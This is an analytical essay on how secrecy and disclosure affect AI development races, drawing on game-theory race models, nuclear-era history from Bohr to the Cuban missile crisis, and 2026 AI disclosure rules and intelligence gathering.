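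But Israel's neighbours have had decades to get used to a capability that changes slowly. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated the arsenal at 90 warheads in November 2026, the same number as in 2021. Other estimates vary widely, but the exact number matters little to a country with no bombs, since 60 could destroy it as surely as 400. AI models, by contrast, can improve greatly within a year, so a rival that tolerated last year's model may not tolerate this year's. And if two AI projects are close, whether a rival thinks it is ahead or behind may depend on how capable it estimates the other's model to be.

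Silence is also more dangerous while a capability is still growing. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one enemy that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike early if it were becoming strong. Ambiguity can be the country's best choice, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Israel's arsenal is now complete, so Israel has less to fear from an enemy that would strike early than the developer of a fast-improving AI system does.

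Doubt is also unlikely to replace AI development the way it replaces weapons in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Weapons in the model are useful only in war or as a deterrent, but companies build AI to sell it, and governments want it for science and administration. Both would keep investing even if a bluff deterred every enemy.

The 1969 understanding also depended on a clear line and a powerful patron. Israel could avoid testing its bomb, but a company that sells access to an AI model lets thousands of strangers test it every day. The United States could protect Israel from punishment and offer Egypt aid, but no outside power has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing. China is also much better able to match an American AI project than Egypt was to match Dimona, and its government could start without public pressure. A government that kept its strongest models for emergencies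 and never sold them would come closest to Israel's policy, but its rivals would still have to guess how much the models had improved since they last had good information about them.

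## Formal models of what rivals' knowledge does to a race

Egypt had little prospect of matching Israel's bomb, but AI developers in a close race can choose to go faster by taking fewer precautions. Since 2013, several groups of researchers have used game theory to work out how that choice changes when rivals know more about one another.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much of the later work extends. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI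 works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster is equally bad for every team.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The upper limit on capability (the capability range) determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If capabilities run only from 0 to 0.5, such a team beats any fully careful one, but if they run from 0 to 10, dropping precautions rarely changes the result.

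Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They compare three cases: public information, where everyone knows every team's capability; private information, where each team knows only its own; and no information, where teams do not know even their own. A closed project is closest to the private-information case, since its developer knows roughly how well it is doing and its rivals do not.

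### Why a leader cuts safety when a rival is close

Suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake it with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 (the leader's 0.6 chance of success times 0.5), so the laggard overtakes.

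If the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, the laggard must go below 0.2 to win, but losing is now worth 0.2 to it, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The most safety the leader can keep without being overtaken is the gap divided by the enmity. Here that is 0.4, so the leader accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.5, it could take every precaution and still win. At enmity 1, a gap of 0.2 would limit its safety to 0.2.

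When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful because they are probably ahead, and weak teams take risks. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by one plus the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. As the range of capabilities grows, the chance of two weak teams falls faster than the chance of a close race. Private information is therefore safer than public information when the range is wide.

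With no information, both teams choose the same level of safety and each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in every race it would have won anyway.

The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Capability range | No information | Private information | Public information |
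|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Revealing both teams' capabilities raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent at enmity 1 and a range of 2, but lowers it from 56 to 42 percent at enmity 0.5 and a range of 1. In the latter case, even the strongest possible team would choose a safety of only 0.67 if it did not know its rival's capability, whereas a team that knew it was ahead by 0.5 would take every precaution. Low enmity alone does not make public information safer, since at enmity 0.5 revealing capabilities raises the risk once the range exceeds about 1.67.

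Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information about teams' capabilities can be safer than private information when enmity and the capability range are both low. Their abstract therefore oversimplifies when it says that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private or public information, but secrecy cannot bring this about, because a developer that hides its test results still sees them itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to having no information, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that now test every model they train know much more about their own capability.

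More teams make the race more dangerous when information is public. When it is private, extra teams can make the race safer if the range of possible team capabilities is wide, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model has two states, and a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At a decisiveness of zero, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As decisiveness rises, a state with a small lead becomes more certain to win.

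The table shows how this affects two equally capable rivals that can see each other. The risks follow from the model's payoffs at an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |

At a decisiveness of 2, a state that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. But it would also face a 10 percent chance of disaster if it won, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.55 to 0.54. Equal rivals therefore stay fully safe. At a decisiveness of 6, the same cut raises the expected payoff, and each side keeps cutting until its safety is 0.37.

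Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, the two cases are equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6. As decisiveness falls below that and luck matters more, close rivals that know each other's capabilities soon become careful, because they have little to gain from cutting corners. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and they become careful more slowly.

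The crossover at 6 is specific to this example. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a perfectly decisive race, in which luck plays no part. At the same enmity and range, their formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is private or public, so secrecy would have almost no advantage in this example even in that case.

Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe it is high when they expect fast progress or feel certain about the key technical facts. In a working-paper version, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that physicists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but by 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take. By the same reasoning, the AI race is fairly decisive if developers can predict how much more computing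 power will improve a model, and less so if they are still looking for a method that works. Openness would then help most early on, when developers have the least to reveal.

The risk also rises if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. This kind of race describes AI better than one in which only the winner's safety matters, because several companies release powerful models.

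### Laggards that gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the dangerous ones, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that learns enough can use the technology without risk.

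If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is unlikely to work, the laggard waits. Catching up then raises the risk, because it gives the laggard a reason to compete. If enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard uses it before understanding it. Catching up then lowers the risk, because with more knowledge the laggard can achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who gives up when far behind but cuts corners when only a little behind, because that is the only way to win.

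The two models disagree partly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot wait to learn more. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is level with its rival may do better to hold back, since it has a good chance of being first to develop a version that is both powerful and safe.

A laboratory experiment supports the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies for at least five rounds. In each round they chose safe or unsafe development, and the company that made the most development steps won. Both players saw the same information, and falling behind led players to develop unsafely. Participants in a game have much less to lose than a government does, so the result is better evidence of how people react to falling behind than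 of how states would behave.

Stafford and colleagues assume that both states always know the true gap, so they do not directly compare secrecy with openness. They warn, however, that a world without secrets could turn a harmless laggard into a capable one. Openness could therefore increase the risk even if it corrected every mistaken estimate of the gap, because it can also pass on knowledge.

### Uncertainty and the room for a pause

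In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in the interest of each of two states to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a state can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

They find that states have more reason to pause when the outcome of the race is more uncertain. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, the table shows the smallest loss from a catastrophe that would lead a state to pause, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The figures are calculated from the paper's equations.

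| | Uncertainty of 0.1 | Uncertainty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pause even if the rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Greater uncertainty helps because a state gains less by racing. When an equal rival has paused, a state that races wins 82 percent of the time at the lower level of uncertainty and 68 percent at the higher level.

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one side always wins, and the uncertainty is the reciprocal of decisiveness. They interpret the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but such doubt would not affect the choice in this model, because it would make victory and catastrophe less likely in the same proportion. The result is better evidence for Emery-Xu and colleagues' point that states take fewer risks when a small advantage adds little to their chance of winning.

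Roussel and colleagues also suspect that states would be more willing to pause if they were unsure who was ahead, but they leave this for future work. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas support this only in some cases, since private information is sometimes more dangerous than public information. Roussel and colleagues' paper has seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Readers can check the equations regardless, but the paper's interpretation of them favours a policy the institute already supports.

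### When rivals can respond to each other

If a race lasts long enough for rivals to react to each other, openness can also help them cooperate, because each can see whether the other is holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. Once the more advanced company moves ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies can pace themselves, going no faster than safety research, or they can race.

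Companies race when the risk is low, and pacing is stable when the risk is high. In between, either can happen, and a company may hold back because it expects that if it races, its rival will start racing too.

Hidden models weaken this threat. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and companies deploy each model six months after developing it. A company that secretly starts racing will be three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but the first company keeps its lead. At intermediate risk, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough. At very high risk, the companies can sustain pacing however long the delay, and at low risk they cannot sustain it at all.

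More openness does not always help, even in this kind of race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the same economists study companies that can stop for good but learn only after a delay that their rival has stopped. Each company fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Both will probably stop if trust is high, but they race until disaster if it is very low.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can first hurt and then help. In one example, each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The companies may still stop together if the average delay in detecting a stop is more than about 2.3 times the average time a race takes to end in disaster. With a somewhat shorter delay, each company prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Once the delay falls below about 0.56 times the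 average time to disaster, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

In these two models, companies benefit from knowing quickly whether a rival has sped up or stopped. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the information is instead about how capable each rival is. Companies can start racing when they learn that their capabilities are close, but knowing what their rivals are doing can help the same companies avoid a race.

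### What the models leave out

In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. One reason for caution is that their model and that of Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as fixed, so better information can change how careful a state is but not how much it spends. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets greatly, but in their own main example, American spending on the Manhattan Project grew from almost nothing to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944. The model therefore leaves out an important pressure in races, the pressure to spend more, which the United States faced over missiles after Sputnik.

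States in these two models also cannot spy on one another, make agreements or choose what to reveal, so how much each rival knows is an assumption of the models.

These models leave out mistaken beliefs, which is their most important omission for judging closed AI projects. Under private information, a team does not know its rival's capability, but it knows the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is, so its estimates are right on average. The models therefore contain no inflated estimates and cannot show whether secrecy produces them.

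Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. In their account, American officials believed they were far behind and took a risky course, which they might have avoided if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. But the officials were wrong, because the missile gap was imaginary, while a state in the model that thinks it is probably behind is right to think so. The example is evidence that a false estimate can speed up a race, a possibility the model does not cover.

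A hypothetical case adds false beliefs to Armstrong and colleagues' rule for leaders. Enmity is 0.6, and the leader may be wrong about the gap, while the laggard knows the true gap and can predict the leader's level of safety.

| True gap | Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Leader | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
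| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 1 | Laggard | 15% |

Telling the leader the truth cuts the risk from 75 percent to zero if it wrongly thinks a distant rival is close, but raises the risk from 15 to 75 percent if it wrongly thinks a close rival is distant. A leader that hedges, like the government in the earlier planning example, will act as if its rival were closer than its best estimate suggests, so secrecy can make it reckless even when that estimate is correct.

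Whether openness would calm a race therefore depends on which mistake rivals are making, and that cannot be determined from the models. American analysts made both kinds of mistake during the Cold War.

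## What different kinds of disclosure do to a rival

In the simplest of those models, rivals either know each other's capability or don't. A real developer can choose which facts about a project to disclose: that it exists, its aims, its safety measures, how capable the technology is, and how the technology works. A rival can check some of these facts much more easily than others, and only some help it catch up.

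| Disclosure | What a rival learns | Can the rival check it? | Does it help the rival catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone thinks the technology is worth the money | Often, from buildings, purchases and staff | Little, though it may persuade the rival to start |
| Aims | Whether the developer means to sell, share or dominate | Hardly, and aims can change | No |
| Safety methods | How the developer tries to prevent accidents and misuse | It can test a published method, but not whether the developer uses it | Only if the method also improves performance |
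| Level of capability | How far ahead or behind it is | Yes, if it can test the product or watch a demonstration | Indirectly, by showing that a result is possible |
| How the technology works | Designs, code or production methods | Yes, by building it | Yes, often greatly |

The most reassuring facts are often the hardest to check. A government that fears domination wants to know a project's aims, but a project can promise to share the benefits whatever its aims are, and a new leader can break that promise. A rival can confirm that a production method works by using it, but the rival then has the technology too.

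### Bohr's case for approaching Moscow

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Western Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before they finished it. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the project had advanced. The project was immense, but Bohr (1944) told the prime minister the following May, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, that it had taken much less effort than people might have expected. Other countries could therefore hope to repeat it.

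In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) published parts of his wartime memoranda. In his 1944 memorandum to President Roosevelt, he warned that without timely agreement on control, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted to start with private talks in which the allies would ask one another how they would respond if the known possibilities of atomic physics became real. These talks would have revealed something about the project's existence and aims without requiring anyone to explain how to build a bomb.

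The second part of Bohr's plan went much further. It would give every country full access to scientific discoveries and let international controllers enter every major technical enterprise, industrial or military. Bohr thought governments would accept this only in exchange for a guarantee of common security. In March 1945 he wrote that if the Allies waited until others were well advanced with their own preparations, the offer might look like an attempt at coercion.

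J. Robert Oppenheimer described how Churchill and Roosevelt responded to Bohr in lectures that The New York Review of Books published. When Bohr met Churchill, Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, began bickering, and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt listened to Bohr at length in August 1944, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. But when Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park in September, they rejected telling the world about the bomb, insisted on the highest secrecy and asked for a careful watch on Bohr. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private approach to Stalin first and a public explanation only later.

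At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. He mentioned it casually and without his own interpreter, and he proposed nothing. Stalin's spies had told him about the project, so Truman disclosed a fact Stalin already knew and left him to guess at American aims.

Holloway doubts that an earlier approach would have changed Stalin's mind. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr understood that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet government. Bohr hoped a generous offer might change that character. In 1950 he acknowledged that openness would demand bigger changes from countries that had developed in "temporary seclusion". Like Eisenhower's later Open Skies offer, the bargain was therefore less attractive to Moscow.

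Bohr answered this objection in a 1948 memorandum to the American secretary of state. He argued that the offer would do good even if Moscow refused it, because refusing would amount to admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause. A refusal might have won over some neutral opinion, but it would not have slowed the Soviet bomb project. The private talks he proposed in 1944 were a better idea, since they would have revealed little that Soviet spies had not already supplied.

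### Bostrom's case for partial openness

Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction for AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He favours openness about safety methods, as long as it does not reveal too much else. Developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it performs well, so safety work has more to gain from outsiders' criticism. He also favours openness about aims, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. In the models, this would mean lower enmity.

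Bostrom is much more worried about the release of scientific methods and computer code. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose it takes another six months to make a working system safe. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place or skip the work. With more competitors near the front, at least one is also more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

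He finds that openness about capability has mixed effects. It helps societies prepare and makes it easier for a government to see when to take control of a project, but in some models it makes a race more dangerous. This is consistent with the formal results, in which the effect of public information depends on how close the rivals are.

One compromise would be to publish methods while advanced AI is far off and close the project later. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, others can't rely on its present openness to guarantee them a share in the eventual benefits.

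Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggests that a developer could disclose its aims more convincingly by publishing the code that defines a system's objective and withholding the code that makes the system good at pursuing it. Outsiders could then see what the system is for without being able to copy it. But they would still need proof that the developer had trained the system on the published objective, and Krakovna concedes that it is hard to verify how much technical information an organisation is sharing.

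Bostrom's distinction is useful, but he gives too little attention to whether rivals believe what they are told. A statement of peaceful aims can build trust only if the rival believes it, and a rival that already suspects a bid for domination may read it as a cover story. His categories also overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and later made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

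### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. General Groves had asked the physicist Henry Smyth to prepare it. Smyth says in the report that citizens can decide policy wisely only if they are informed, and that he was writing for scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to others. Groves also wanted a single approved account to show tens of thousands of former employees what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret.

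Groves protected technical details but allowed the general outline to be disclosed, since he expected the Soviets to learn it easily. His critics thought the outline was more valuable than the details. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who judges that the critics were "more right than wrong" in the late 1940s. A country that knows which methods worked can avoid spending years on the others.

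Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a guide to separating uranium isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve. It also served as an introductory textbook for the thousands of people drafted into the Soviet bomb project. Spies supplied some of what Smyth had left out, but that material had to stay within a small circle, whereas anyone could study the published book. Because the Soviets had both, nobody can work out how much time the book saved by itself.

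One deletion may have made matters worse. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington state. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and enough of them can shut a reactor down. The editors deleted the sentence about poisoning from the next edition. The Russian translation mainly followed that later edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that it included the deleted sentence. A Soviet reader had evidently compared the two editions, and would have learned from the deletion which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

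The report gave the Soviet Union a useful outline of how to build a bomb but disclosed very little about what the United States meant to do with its own. It therefore helped the Soviets catch up without giving them much reason to feel safer.

### Sputnik

Sputnik revealed a capability but not the technology behind it. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957, radio operators in many countries could pick up its signal and confirm for themselves that a Soviet rocket had put an object into orbit. This strongly suggested that the rocket could also carry a bomb to another continent. American engineers learned little from the launch about how to build a better rocket.

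Morgan (2023) describes a widespread fear that the United States had fallen behind in high technology, which grew when an American rocket carrying a satellite exploded on its launch pad. Eisenhower and then Kennedy sped up the satellite and human spaceflight programmes. The Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missile programmes were already under way, but they also received more resources.

Americans correctly judged what the Soviet rocket could do but greatly overestimated how many there were. A demonstration shows what one machine can do at its best, and outsiders may then assume that the developer can repeat it at scale. An AI company that publishes a remarkable test score creates a similar problem, because outsiders cannot tell from the score how many copies of the model the company can afford to run.

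### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

The American government deliberately disclosed its superiority on 21 October 1961. Roswell Gilpatric told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* give figures for American forces, including 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, but none for Soviet forces. Gilpatric also announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman.

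Soviet leaders already knew how few long-range missiles they had, but they learned from Roswell Gilpatric's speech that Washington knew it too. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric explained that the administration wanted to convince Moscow it would meet any threat to Berlin, and to win over its NATO allies to its strategy. Kennedy read the speech in advance. American officials also briefed NATO governments in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them, so Moscow had a second source for the message.

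Seven months later, Khrushchev proposed putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) concludes that he saw changing the balance of power as by far the plan's most important advantage. Forty launchers there would have increased the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States by more than half. According to a Soviet source the CIA considered reliable, Khrushchev had decided by mid-January 1962 to redress the imbalance that year, which he could not do with missiles based at home. The timing fits the idea that the speech pushed him to that decision. But the same source said his main consideration was frustration over Berlin, and the CIA analysts reconstructed his reasoning without access to Soviet archives.

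Later historians disagree about Khrushchev's motives. Gaddis (2008), in *The Cold War*, rejects the old view that he acted mainly because Soviet weakness had been exposed, and thinks he chiefly wanted to protect the Cuban revolution and spread it through Latin America. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, reports that files on American covert operations against Cuba strengthened the case that Moscow was defending the island. Radchenko and Zubok draw on recently released Soviet documents in *Blundering on the brink*, and cite both a fear of invasion and resentment of American assertiveness in Europe.

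In *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, Zelikow (2018) considers the defence of Cuba more of a cover story. He points out that the Soviets had settled a military aid package for Cuba a month earlier without any such missiles, and that Khrushchev planned to force the Berlin question in November 1962, just when the missiles would be ready. On 12 May Khrushchev was furious about a magazine article by Stewart Alsop, a journalist the Kennedy administration had used to publicise American nuclear superiority. By his own account, Khrushchev thought of the missile plan the following week. No document records him linking the plan to Berlin, so Zelikow infers the connection from the timing.

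Gilpatric's speech probably contributed to the Cuban deployment without being its main cause. If Khrushchev was mainly protecting Castro, he might have sent the missiles anyway. If he wanted leverage over Berlin, the speech mattered more, because Washington had publicly called his bluff and he now needed real missiles. The growing American arsenal would have worried him even without the speech, but publicity made Soviet weakness embarrassing as well as dangerous. Khrushchev also expected to need a decade to match American long-range missiles. Like the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, he had a reason to try a risky shortcut.

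### What AI developers disclose in 2026

AI developers disclose most through the products they sell and the "system cards" they publish with new models. A system card typically gives test scores, safety test results and known failures, but much less detail about how the developer made the model. OpenAI set this pattern in 2023, when it published GPT-4's exam results but withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

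California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days. The law exempts these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests.

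The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the riskiest models send the EU's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries if these would help others assess or reduce the risks. They also keep records of each model's design, size and training computation, which the office can request in confidence.

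| Fact | What a foreign rival can read or test | What a regulator may also receive | What the company can usually keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Released models | Some information about models in internal use | Most early projects |
| Aims | Public statements and rules for a model's behaviour | Little more | Business and research plans |
| Safety methods | Risk frameworks and summaries of tests | Fuller risk reports and incident reports | Details of its security |
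| Level of capability | Test scores, and the product itself | Risk assessments of models in internal use | Most results from unreleased models |
| How the technology works | Selected research and a summary of the training data | Design, size and training computation | Code, weights and most training methods |

From public disclosures, a foreign rival learns most about models already on sale, which it could have tested itself, and least about unreleased models, which are the most likely to cause a worst-case inference. Regulators in California and the EU receive some information about unreleased models, but confidential reports to them cannot reassure the Chinese government. Spies may also try to steal these reports, especially if they describe how a model works.

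Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish under SB 53, though they generally have to describe what they remove and why. Disclosing a redaction is better than silently deleting a sentence, as the editors of the Smyth Report did, but it still shows a foreign analyst where to look.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, adds outside audits. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find out whether a company follows its own safety rules, which a published framework cannot show. But Chinese officials would have to trust an auditor chosen by an American company, and a favourable audit of the company's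 controls would not show how capable its best model was.

These rules also leave out some of the projects that rivals have most reason to fear. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes. A Chinese laboratory that serves only its home market has little reason to file anything in California or Europe, so American officials would still have to estimate its progress from outside.

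## What outsiders can learn about AI projects and how they read them

American and Chinese officials can estimate a foreign laboratory's progress by photographing data centres, counting chips, reading papers, following hiring, testing products and spying. These methods reveal a lot about what a developer has built or sold, but much less about the strongest models it uses internally.

### Data centres and chips

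The buildings are the easiest part of an AI project to see. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates for the largest AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news reports and satellite images. They then study permits and company disclosures and estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is a useful clue because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site must remove. Epoch AI began with 13 American sites and by mid-2026 covered 99, most of them in the United States, which together had 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

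Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a Nebraska site at 237 megawatts, with the capacity of 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. For late 2028 it projects 395 megawatts and the capacity of 904,000 H100s. Power would rise by two-thirds while capacity more than quadrupled, because newer chips compute more per watt. An analyst who measured the power correctly but guessed the wrong generation of chips could be wrong about capacity by a factor of almost three. Epoch also labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses the site "speculative". A photograph does not show whether the chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

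Satellites reveal less about China's total capacity, which is spread over many sites. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) cites an Epoch estimate that the United States had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, a ratio of roughly five to one. The RAND Corporation thought the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as ten to one. Either ratio should reassure Washington but gives Beijing a reason to worry.

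Chip sales provide a separate check, since few companies make advanced AI chips, but smuggling and overseas rentals complicate the count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Official sales figures don't include those chips. A count of chips inside China also omits any that Chinese companies rent in other countries, such as Malaysia, where Epoch tracks two large sites.

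### Papers, hiring and products

Three leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose their training code or the size of their models and datasets, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. These companies have kept quiet for years, unlike the physicists whose sudden silence Flerov noticed, so a foreign analyst can learn almost nothing from one more unpublished method.

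Chinese developers often publish more and can be candid about their weaknesses. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper on its V4 model, released in April 2026, that V4 trails the best models by roughly 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Job advertisements can show what a developer plans to build. A company advertising for engineers to link 100,000 chips is probably preparing a large training run. Outsiders can also track migration, because researchers who change countries take their knowledge with them. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a sharp fall in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States. Such figures are better evidence of how fast a country may progress over several years than of what its best model can do now.

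Released models are the best evidence of capability, especially when anyone can download the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it had rented, so it did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to test the model (CAISI, 2026). Chinese researchers cannot do this with the leading American models, whose weights are secret, and Anthropic does not officially offer its Claude models in China.

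### Theft and distillation

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google, where the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly starting a company in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files would help someone build a computing cluster but would not show how good Google's next model was.

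Companies do not always report thefts. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI decided not to tell the public, and *The New York Times* revealed the break-in more than a year later. Companies also give secrets away by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published about 500,000 lines of code from its programming tool, Claude Code, but not the weights of the model behind it.

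Distillation leaves more evidence, because a developer can see the questions competitors ask its model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That summer Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. However, Anthropic cannot see what a competitor did with Claude's answers.

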